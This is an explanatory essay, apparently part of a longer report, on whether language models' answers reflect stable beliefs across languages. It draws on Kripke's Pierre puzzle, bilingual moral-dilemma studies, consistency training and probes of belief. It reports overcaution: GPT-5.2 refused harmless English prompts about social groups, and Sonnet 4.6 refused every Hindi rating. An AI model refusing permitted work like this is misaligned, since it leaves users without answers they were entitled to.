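In an informal test from March 2026, four more recent models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 in four languages, with 20 samples per rating. In Arabic, the ratings were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality changed little. Cultural stereotypes don't predict all of the results. For example, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese.

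The two larger models' ratings varied more between languages than the two smaller models' did, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points against 4.2 for both small models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test had few topics and only one translation of each question, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of wording the way Levy Yeyati and colleagues did. The models were also asked how important and positive each topic is "for society" without being told which society. A model that took the Arabic question to be about Arab countries and the English one to be about the United States could give different ratings even if its views were the same in both languages.

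### Refusals that depend on language

Sonnet 4.6 refused to rate the topics in all 20 Hindi samples and never refused in the other languages. A comparison of answers can't include these refusals, but they are a clear effect of language.

The pattern of refusals is often hard to explain. Barmettler had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his comparison because it refused 98% of the referendum questions when he gave it the short German text. It refused 54% in Romansh, and only 13% when he gave it the full German booklet, which includes the arguments for and against. Grok, by contrast, refused between 50% and 73% of the French questions when the text was longer and hardly any when it was short. Barmettler also cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English.

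Models sometimes give fewer usable answers in languages they know less well, but they can also refuse more often in English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, unusable replies to the Political Compass were rarest in English, at 0.3% to 1.8%, and most common in Persian. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of those refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused nothing in either language.

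The authors suspect that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words, because developers do most of their safety training in English. That would fit the numbers, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data. If they are right, the English wording triggered GPT-5.2's refusal, and its answer in Swahili doesn't reflect a different view of the question.

The subject also affects how often models refuse. On open-ended medical questions in nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The older GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu.

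## What disagreement between languages shows about belief

GPT-4o-mini took opposite sides on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkish, and it is tempting to conclude that the model had no view on the matter. That conclusion needs more than the two answers:

1. The model gives one answer to the source question and a conflicting answer to the translated question, and does so again when each is repeated.
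2. The two questions mean the same thing.
3. The model understands both questions and connects them, so that it treats them as being about the same thing.
4. Each answer states what the model treats as true.
5. A model with a stable belief about the matter would draw on it every time it answered such a question.
6. Therefore, the model has no stable belief about the matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but any of them can be false. Premise 1 is unsupported if researchers asked each question only once. Repeating the questions can also make the translation unnecessary, because if a model answers yes and no about equally often in English, its answers are already evidence against a stable belief. Premise 2 fails if a translator misplaces a "not" or turns "most" into "many". Someone who reads both languages can check for such errors. Premises 3 to 5 are harder to check because they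 concern how the model arrives at its answers. The best-known counterexample to this kind of inference is about a person.

### Kripke's puzzle about Pierre

In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), Saul Kripke describes a Frenchman named Pierre who speaks only French. Pierre has heard good things about a distant city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an unattractive part of London. His neighbours speak no French, so he learns English by talking to them, without translation. He learns that his city is called "London", dislikes what he sees of it, and assents to "London is not pretty". He still assents to "Londres est jolie", because he assumes Londres is a different city.

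To describe what Pierre believes, Kripke uses two principles that seem obvious. Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, sets them out along these lines:

- **Disquotation:** if a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence says.
- **Translation:** if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true in that language.

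The puzzle then takes five steps.

1. Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Pierre therefore has contradictory beliefs. But he may be a brilliant logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. Logic alone cannot show him that one of his beliefs is false, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it.

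A stronger form of disquotation creates a worse problem by adding that a speaker who isn't hiding anything will assent to a sentence if he believes what it says. Pierre doesn't assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But by step 3, he does believe it. The contradiction is now in the description of Pierre's beliefs rather than in the beliefs themselves.

Kripke was defending the theory that a name contributes only its bearer to the meaning of a sentence. Critics had objected that, on this theory, anyone who believes that Superman can fly must also believe that Clark Kent can. Kripke showed that the same problem arises for Pierre without assuming the theory. The problem can also arise within one language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* recounts Kripke's example of Peter, who has come across a politician and a pianist,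 both named Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. Peter can accept and reject the same English sentence, depending on whether he takes it to be about the politician or the pianist.

### The main replies

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, holds that Pierre's beliefs are consistent because they could all be true together. He imagines a world in which London has decayed into slums, while Bristol has become beautiful and been renamed after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call Bristol "Londres". In that world Pierre would have heard the same stories and seen the same streets, and all his beliefs would be true. Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" don't always give the exact content of a belief. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true because of both what is in Pierre's head and how he is connected to the real London.

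Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, argues that Pierre really does have contradictory beliefs but has a complete excuse for them. He keeps the simple disquotation principle and rejects the stronger one. In *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?* (2023), he explains this with "guises", the different ways in which a person can take the same proposition. Someone believes a proposition p if

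∃g (they grasp p by means of g, and BEL(they, p, g)),

where g is a guise and BEL stands for inward assent. They withhold belief from p if there is a guise under which they grasp p but do not assent to it. Both can be true at once, as long as the guises differ. Pierre believes that London is pretty under the guise he acquired in France and withholds that belief under the one he acquired in England. Philosophers who take this line also revise the rule about rationality. On their version, contradictory beliefs make a person irrational only if she holds both of them in the same way.

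Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, treat beliefs as particular things in a person's mind, built partly out of "notions" of individuals. Pierre has two notions of London and hasn't linked them. The sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true or false depending on which notion the speaker is talking about. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) also counts belief tokens instead of types, and describes cases like Pierre's as common.

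Ruth Barcan Marcus blamed the disquotation principle for the puzzle about Pierre. She held that assenting to something amounts to believing it only if it is possible. No city can be both pretty and not pretty, so Pierre can't believe that Londres is pretty and London is not, even if he says so. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, objects that each half of that sentence is possible on its own, so Pierre still ends up with two beliefs that can't both be true, which is nearly as puzzling.

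*Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* replies, more sceptically, that nothing justifies attributing either belief to Pierre. Kripke never officially chose a solution, but according to Salmon, he leaned towards saying that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty.

The choice between most of these replies matters little for the belief test, because Lewis, Salmon, and Crimmins and Perry all accept that Pierre has beliefs, though they disagree about how to describe them. He would always give one answer in French and the opposite answer in English, so his same-question baseline would be 100% and his cross-lingual consistency on this question would be zero. His beliefs also affect how he feels. He looks forward to visiting Londres one day and is unhappy in London. His answers conflict because he doesn't realize that the two questions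 are about the same city, so it would be wrong to infer from them that he has no settled beliefs about it.

### A model that can translate "Londres"

Pierre's conflicting beliefs are excusable because he doesn't know that Londres is London. The same ignorance can't explain a current language model's conflicting answers, because the model will translate "Londres" as "London" when asked. Ohmer and colleagues had the tested model write the translation for this reason.

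Crimmins and Perry's account helps describe what may still go wrong. Someone who discovers that two of her acquaintances are the same person can merge her two notions of that person, or keep both and link them, which makes it easier to change her mind if she was mistaken. Pierre's notions have no link. A model that translates the city's name correctly must have some link, but it may not use that link when answering a question about the city. If each question arrives in a separate conversation, the two answers also never appear together in the model's context, whereas a person with linked notions would probably notice the conflict eventually.

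The model would then be failing to use information it has, which makes disagreement stronger evidence against a single belief than it is in Pierre's case. If a model can translate both questions perfectly and still gives opposite answers, it probably does not have one belief that governs its answers in both languages, though it may have a separate belief for each.

Another version of Kripke's story suggests a test. Pierre assents in French to the sentence that if New York is pretty, London is pretty too. In English he holds that London is not pretty. Together these imply that New York isn't pretty, but Pierre cannot draw that conclusion. A researcher could give a model one premise in French and the other in English and see whether it draws the conclusion. If it does, it can connect "Londres" with "London" when it is given both names together. The researcher could then show the model its own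 conflicting answers from separate conversations and ask whether both can be true. Pierre would see no conflict between his answers, so a model that spots one is unlike him.

With obscure names, a model may be closer to Pierre's position. Bandarkar and colleagues' experiment with original spellings suggests that models don't always connect the forms of a name in two scripts. A model may also fail to connect a name that is spelled the same in two languages, such as "Canberra" in English and German, just as Peter took "Paderewski" to name two different people.

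### Five readings of a disagreement

A model can give conflicting answers to a well-translated question in different languages because it has no belief about the answer, but at least four other things can also cause the conflict. The table lists the five explanations, the premise each one rejects, and an observation that would support it.

| Reading | Premise rejected | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
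| The model has no belief on the matter | None | Its answers also change with rewording in one language and don't fit its answers to related questions |
| It has a belief but did not retrieve it | 5 | A hint that doesn't give away the answer corrects one of the answers more often than extra attempts do |
| It has two beliefs tied to languages | 3 or 5 | Each answer survives rewording in its own language, and the model draws matching conclusions from it there |
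| It understood a different question | 3 | Its restatements of the two questions differ, and a clearer wording removes the disagreement |
| It fitted the answer to a presumed audience | 4 | Naming the reader's country changes the answer within one language, and naming the same country in both languages removes the disagreement |

Stable answers don't establish two beliefs, because a response bias can also be stable. The reverse question would expose such a bias, but related questions are more informative. For example, GPT-3.5 gave the outdated answer in Chinese that Lionel Messi played for Barcelona. If the model had a separate belief in Chinese, it should also have placed him in the Spanish league when asked in Chinese. If it instead placed him in the French league, it more likely failed to retrieve his transfer when asked about his club. The experiments with hints and with reasoning in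 other languages suggest that retrieval failures are common for facts, though some of the apparent recoveries are lucky guesses.

Emergency numbers illustrate the last two readings in the table. Suppose a model answers 911 in English and 112 in German when asked which number to call for an ambulance. Both answers can be right, since 911 is the American number and 112 the German one. The model may have treated the questions as being about different countries, or it may have recognized that no country was named and picked the one where the reader probably lives. In either case, the disagreement should disappear once both questions include "in Germany". If it doesn't, the model either has the fact wrong in one language or failed to retrieve it.

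On contested matters, an answer fitted to the audience is harder to distinguish from a belief tied to a language. A model that supports the Greek position in a dispute with Turkey when asked in Greek may be fitting its answer to a Greek reader, or it may be drawing on Greek text that mostly takes that side. A researcher can ask in Greek but say that the answer is for a Turkish reader. If the answer switches sides, the audience matters; otherwise, the language does. But the answer may also switch because the model argues for whichever country the prompt mentions, so the test should include readers from countries with no stake in the dispute.

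Some of these distinctions may not be sharp. On Schwitzgebel's view, having a belief is a matter of fitting a pattern of behaviour, and a model that affirms and uses a claim in English but denies it in German only partly fits the pattern. There may be no fact about what the model really believes beyond which answers and inferences it produces in each language. A description of these is still useful for predicting what the model will do next. No published study seems to have run all these checks on the same questions.

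### Bilingual people and the footbridge

The belief test relies on the expectation that a competent bilingual person will give the same answer in both languages. Psychologists have tested this for moral dilemmas and found that it does not always hold.

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the reader stands on a bridge over a railway line and can save five people from an oncoming train only by pushing a heavy man into its path. In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read it either in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned later in life. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. The gap ranged from 7.5 points among Koreans to 65 points among learners of Hebrew, but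 the Hebrew group had only 18 people. Without them, the figures were 21% and 31%.

The second experiment had 725 participants, some native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the rest native English speakers who had learned Spanish. In their native language, 18% were willing to push the man, compared with 44% in the foreign one, a difference twice as large as in the first experiment. Costa and colleagues also used a milder dilemma, in which pulling a switch diverts the train onto a track where it kills one person. In that case, 81% would pull the switch in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

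Guessing can't be the main explanation. It would raise the share on the footbridge from 18% to 44% only if about 81% of the people using a foreign language chose by coin flip. The same amount of guessing would have lowered the share in the switch dilemma from 81% to about 56%, but that share hardly changed.

The result depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader, not on the culture that goes with the language. English speakers were more willing to push the man when reading in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), while Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). The effect was also larger among people who rated their foreign-language skill below average (32 points) than among the rest (20 points).

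Different people answered in each language, so the experiment doesn't show how often a person would change their answer between languages. If the two groups would have responded alike in the same language, the percentages limit the share of people who would give the same answer in both languages to between 38% and 74% for the footbridge dilemma and between 61% and 99% for the switch dilemma. Nobody measured how often the participants would have changed their answers if they had read the same dilemma twice in one language.

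In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom also used the same language, but Costa and colleagues analysed the students as if each had been assigned a language separately. Classmates may resemble each other, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) implies.

### Later studies of the effect

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, again found the effect for the footbridge dilemma but not for the milder one. Costa and colleagues had attributed the effect to weaker emotions in a foreign language. Geipel and colleagues found weaker emotions in both dilemmas, but this did not account for people's choices. They suggest instead that people have less access to the social and moral norms they have learned when they use a foreign language. If so, the effect would be a human counterpart of a model failing to retrieve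 a belief when asked a question.

However, someone may push the man either because she cares less about harming him or because she cares more about saving the five. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) measured the two concerns separately in Russian speakers and report that proficiency and comprehension matter for the effect. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who understood the dilemma less well. Costa and colleagues had excluded 41 people from their first experiment for failing to understand the dilemma.

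*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. Among people with intermediate skill in the foreign language, nearly 85% of the experiments on dilemmas involving direct physical harm found the effect, while about 80% of those on more distant harm did not. Results for highly proficient people followed no clear pattern. The effect also seemed to disappear between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian.

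The number of significant results reveals little about the size of an effect. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe the effects in three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, as small or small to moderate. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found an effect only for direct physical harm, and that effect was below the usual benchmark for a small one. The benchmark is 0.2 on Cohen's h, a common scale for comparing percentages. The effect in Costa and colleagues' second experiment was about 0.57. An effect of 0.2 would have raised the share willing to push the man from 18% to only about 26%. The experiment's famous 26-point difference is therefore probably much larger than the typical effect.

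Early bilinguals may show no effect. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) gave 52 Catalan-Spanish bilingual students 16 dilemmas, half in each language, and found that the language made no difference to their choices. These students resemble the ideal bilingual colleague more than Costa and colleagues' language learners do. But 52 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the study still compared average answers rather than each person's answers to the same dilemma in both languages.

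These results more naturally suggest that language learners' moral answers depend on several considerations, and that a foreign language changes how much weight each one gets. Few people would conclude that the learners have no moral beliefs, and the same caution applies to models on moral questions. The comparison does less to explain inconsistent answers about plain facts, because none of these studies suggests that a fluent bilingual would name a different capital for a country in her second language.

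Costa and colleagues' design would also be useful for models. If a model's verdicts shift in the same direction in every language it handles poorly, weak command of the language is a likely cause. If they shift towards the views of each language's speakers, the more likely cause is the training text or the presumed audience.

### Medical advice and medical facts

People disagree about whether a model should answer some questions consistently across languages. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. They asked each person to choose whether answers to medical questions should rest on current science regardless of language, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language.

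| Group | Respondents | Prefer consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language-technology researchers | 121 | 61.2% |
| Medical professionals | 170 | 53.7% |
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19.2% |

The percentages are averages across the three countries. Among medical professionals, 65% preferred consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Of the six groups (medical professionals and researchers in each country), only the German medical professionals differed significantly from an even split. Some groups were small, though (the Spanish research group had 21 people), so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

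The wording probably affected the result as well. It tied consistency to science and adaptation to cultural identity, and neither position fits someone who wants the same facts everywhere but advice that varies by place. Respondents could also answer "other", but the researchers assigned those answers to one of the two positions where possible and excluded the rest. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice can't separate what a model should say from how it should say it.

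Bui and colleagues distinguish medical facts that are the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, from guidance that differs between countries, such as screening guidelines. American guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. A model that describes a different procedure in each language may therefore be correct in both. Automatic scoring can miss this. In one study that Bui and colleagues review, dietary advice for Indian women scored lower on a benchmark because the fish it mentioned were not on a list for the American market.

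However, language is a poor guide to where someone lives. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires, and each may need different advice. A model that adapts its answer to the language alone will often guess the country wrong. It would do better to ask which country the user is in or to say which country's guideline it is following.

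When Bui and colleagues put the survey question to 11 open models, the answers varied by language. Told to answer as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German. Because the models were playing a role, these results are weak evidence about any views of their own, but they show that even support for ignoring language can vary with the language of the question.

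A test of belief has to separate advice from facts. Advice also depends on the reader's circumstances, so it can change while the model's beliefs about the facts stay the same. Suppose a model recommends starting bowel cancer screening at one age in German and at another in Spanish. The researcher can ask in both languages what starting age the German guideline recommends and whether screening reduces deaths from the disease. If those answers match, the model probably adapted its advice to a different country in each language. If the model gives two different ages for the same edition of the guideline, adaptation can't explain the disagreement.

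## What agreement shows and what other tests add

A model with a single belief would be expected to give matching answers to a well-translated question. Response bias and tempting mistakes can also produce matching answers, but researchers can correct for both. Some other causes are harder to rule out because they produce answers that are stable and often right.

### Matching answers from separate sources

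Ohmer and colleagues pointed out that a model can learn the same correct answer separately from English and German text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo-7B through its training and found that its recall of a fact depended mostly on how often the fact appeared in the training text, whatever the language. But some facts that were rare in other languages carried over from English, especially those involving names.

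Learning facts separately in each language seems to matter most for distant languages. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), a study of older models, found far fewer conflicts between English and German answers than between English and Hindi ones. The paper suggests that similar languages share knowledge through similar words, while distant languages agree mainly because the training data repeats the same facts in each language. This fits the editing experiments by Ifergan and colleagues, in which few edits carried over between languages with different scripts, even where the models' answers often agreed.

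There is also evidence that models represent a fact partly the same way in different languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) blended a model's hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch. Accuracy on the blend generally fell between the accuracies in the two languages. We would expect this if each hidden state were the sum of a part for Ottawa, common to both languages, and a separate part for the language. However, the answer is often the same word in pairs like English and Dutch, so the model could answer correctly from a blend even without a common part.

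Whether a model has one copy of a fact or two hardly matters for predicting its present answers, but it does matter when the fact changes. Someone who reads a correction in a German newspaper will give the corrected answer in English too. A model with separate German and English copies, however, may update only the German one after further training on German text. Under the working definition, neither copy would be a belief that holds across languages.

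A model's answers can also agree across languages because it gives a stock reply. If a developer rewards a chat model in 20 languages for saying that it takes no side on abortion, the model's answers will match, but they will not show how it weighs the arguments. On a factual question, a model might say in every language that a certain vaccine is safe because human raters preferred that sentence, and still advise against the vaccine when a user describes a healthy child. The best way to detect a stock reply is to ask about what follows from it, because a memorized sentence does not influence the model's conclusions.

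### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also make consistency itself the goal of training. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this with 1,000 English word problems in mathematics. The model translated each problem itself, which gave ten language versions, and then answered each version 32 times. Every answer y earned the reward

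R(y) = log q(y),

where q(y) is the share of all 320 answers that equal y. The training then made answers with higher rewards more likely.

If 200 of the 320 answers are 18 and 80 are 16, each 18 scores log 0.625, or −0.47, and each 16 scores log 0.25, or −1.39. These scores don't depend on which answer is correct, so if the correct answer is 16, the training pushes the model towards 18 because it is more common.

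Elhady and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of Qwen 2.5 using MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the smallest model, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the middle one, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. The method also helped with languages absent from the training. When the researchers trained the middle model on Bengali alone, accuracy in the other languages rose by 15.6 points.

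Some of the gain did not depend on agreement between languages. In one comparison, the researchers rewarded each answer only for matching other answers in the same language. This raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 7.8 from the full method. It raised the middle model's accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with about 15, so agreement across languages contributed much more to that model's gain.

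The middle model also became more consistent, both within each language and across languages. The measure of consistency across languages is generous, though. For each language, it uses only the answer, out of 32, that is most common in the other languages. A model that gives this answer once in 32 Swahili answers gets the same Swahili score as one that gives it all 32 times.

Answers to mathematics questions can converge on the correct solution because sound reasoning leads to it in any language, but a contested question has no such solution to converge on. If the same method were applied to Swiss referenda, the model would learn to cast its most frequent earlier vote in every language, even if that vote came from a bias towards yes. Elhady and colleagues hope to extend their method to tasks without checkable answers, but high agreement after such training would be weak evidence of an opinion.

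Consistency gained through training may also depend on question format. *PolyFact* compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. A method called DCO increased consistency most, but its gains did not carry over to free-form answers. A variant that used reinforcement learning to reward agreement, as Elhady and colleagues did, carried over best to free-form answers and new languages, though only on the more multilingual of the two models tested. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* also found weak transfer between subjects, except where the answer formats were similar. It warns that pushing too hard for consistency could erase legitimate differences between languages or impose English answers on all of them.

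Training a model for consistency does not rule out belief. Schools also train people to notice contradictions, and those people still have beliefs. But a researcher who knows that agreement was the training target should treat it as weaker evidence of belief and look for signs that the training did not reward, such as the conclusions the model draws.

### Reasoning in English

Agreement between a model's answers in two languages is more informative when the answers are independent. Two thermometers that show the same temperature support each other, but not if one reading was copied from the other. The answers may not be independent if the model translates a German question into English in its reasoning, solves it in English and translates the answer back.

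Skorobogat and colleagues found that this is common. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating into English sometimes introduces errors that reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided. Elhady and colleagues compared their method, consistency training, with training a model on English data alone to write longer reasoning. Given a Spanish question, the resulting model quotes it, reasons in English and answers in Spanish. The English-only training raised the largest model's accuracy by 20.4 points, nearly as much as consistency training did. A model can therefore improve in many languages by reasoning about every question in English.

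The pattern has exceptions. *HealMed* examined 15 answers per language from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. Nine of the Japanese answers included written reasoning, and in seven of those the reasoning was mostly in Japanese. Seven of the Thai answers included reasoning, and in all seven it was mostly in English. These samples are small and come from one model.

Researchers can try to make the measurements more independent by controlling the language a model reasons in, but instructions alone are unreliable. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model told to always think in German may still think in English, so it also inserts a German sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, also observed models falling back into another language partway through. Some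 developers now reward models for reasoning in one language.

If a model's answers in two languages come from the same English reasoning, their agreement is little evidence that the model would reach the same answer another way. But a model that draws on the same English knowledge for every question does have something like a single state behind its answers in all languages. Similarly, an interpreter who always asks the same expert will give consistent answers in French and German, and those answers reflect one person's opinion. The expert's opinion may still be unstable, and repeating and rewording questions in English can test a model for this more directly than translating them.

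### Four criteria for a belief representation

Behaviour alone may not be enough to identify a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are small separate programs that use a model's hidden state to classify claims as true or false.

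Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | What cross-lingual agreement contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions the model should be able to answer | Nothing, since matching mistakes also count as agreement |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, gives the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning, and covers combinations of sentences | A test of the second requirement |
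| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | Nothing directly |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Nothing directly |

Cross-lingual agreement is mainly evidence about one part of coherence, which is whether a model treats sentences with the same meaning alike. If a model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, it should also treat a sentence and its German translation alike. However, Herrmann and Levinstein apply the coherence criterion to an internal representation, whereas the translation test compares answers.

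Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no criterion is sufficient by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original statements. Coherence alone fails for a similar reason. The claims "believed by most Westerners" may be fairly coherent, so a representation of which claims those are could pass both a coherence test and the translation test without being the model's own belief.

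The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from earlier work, in which truth seemed to lie in different directions in the hidden states for positive and negated statements about cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked some of that work against a baseline that used only the wording of the statements. In two sizes of Llama 2, probes trained on both kinds of statement about cities were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, compared with 50% for the baseline. The pattern was different in two other transfer tests.

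A similar check could compare languages instead of subjects. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) trained probes to detect negation in each of four languages and found that, for most language pairs, a probe trained in one worked well in the other. Detecting negation is much simpler than detecting truth. But if a truth probe trained on English statements also worked on German ones, that would be better evidence of a shared representation than matching answers are.

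Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation probably guided its advice. These tests are limited because nobody fully understands how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its output.

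### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single number, the model's degree of belief in a claim, can predict how it will answer many different questions about the claim. This comes close to testing whether the model uses the belief, without looking inside the model.

The cases come from three fields. In one, the model reads a patient's data and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret werewolf among them, and considers whether a certain player is the werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each field has 500 cases. For each case, the model answers 16 questions by giving a probability, two ratings on a five-point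 scale and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to vote a player out.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability of choosing yes is

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). A higher degree of belief thus always makes yes more likely, and α and β determine how high it has to be and how sharply the answer changes. The researchers estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

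When two cases differed in the answer to a held-out question, the prediction ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The strongest models stayed predictable when the researchers fitted the formula to two fields and applied it to the third.

Several of the decisions were the same choice presented in different ways. In one version, the model could accept a bet that would gain it r points if the claim was true and lose it one point if the claim was false. If z is the model's degree of belief in the claim, the bet is worth taking when r·z − (1 − z) > 0, or z > 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, the model should accept when its degree of belief is above a third. Other versions stated this threshold directly or said that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required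 a higher degree of belief for a bet than for the equivalent choices, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, hardly did.

For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance. This is encouraging for tests that rely on a model's stated answers. A probability also shows how close a yes-or-no decision was.

The beliefs also formed partly during the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. If the same holds for other questions, one English and one German answer can differ just because the model's reasoning varies from run to run.

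Compared with the translation test, this one covers decisions as well as statements, and it would expose many stock replies. But all 16 questions about a case use the same description of the patient or game, so a model that reacted to a particular phrase in it could still be very predictable. Translating the description would reveal this dependence on wording if the reaction disappeared.

### Beliefs alongside other claims

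A model can hold a belief strongly when it considers only that belief, yet abandon it when it considers something else. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally likely but also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile because it has not ruled out an incompatible claim.

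They use probes to sort statements into those a model believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement on. For a believed statement P, they take every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve and probe its reaction to "Given x, P". The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x),

where t is the lowest probability at which the probe still classed a statement as believed. If there are 200 such statements and P stays above t with 176 of them, γ is 0.88.

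Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, though this could be partly because the models were tested on the same statements with the same probing method.

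A perfectly sensible believer should score close to 1 on the city statements, because most of the other statements are irrelevant to any given one. For example, learning that Surat is in India is no reason to doubt that Oslo is in Norway. The shortfall probably comes more from irrelevant text disturbing the model or the probe than from real conflicts between beliefs. Dies and colleagues also found that the values depended on how they estimated the conditional probabilities, so the ranking of statements is more informative than the values.

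To test whether stability matters for behaviour, one study paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability. The model was asked whether each statement was true, then its answer was challenged three times, as a user who disagrees might do. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points per challenge. The confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations, and in one it lay entirely on the side where the more stable statement moved more. Movement includes increases in confidence, so these results do not show how often a model backed down.

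The translation test does not check whether a model keeps its answer when challenged. Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so a model could give the same answer in 30 languages but abandon it after the first objection in any of them. A model could also defend Messi's current club firmly in English and his former club just as firmly in Chinese, and each answer would look stable until someone compared them.

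### Adding irrelevant context

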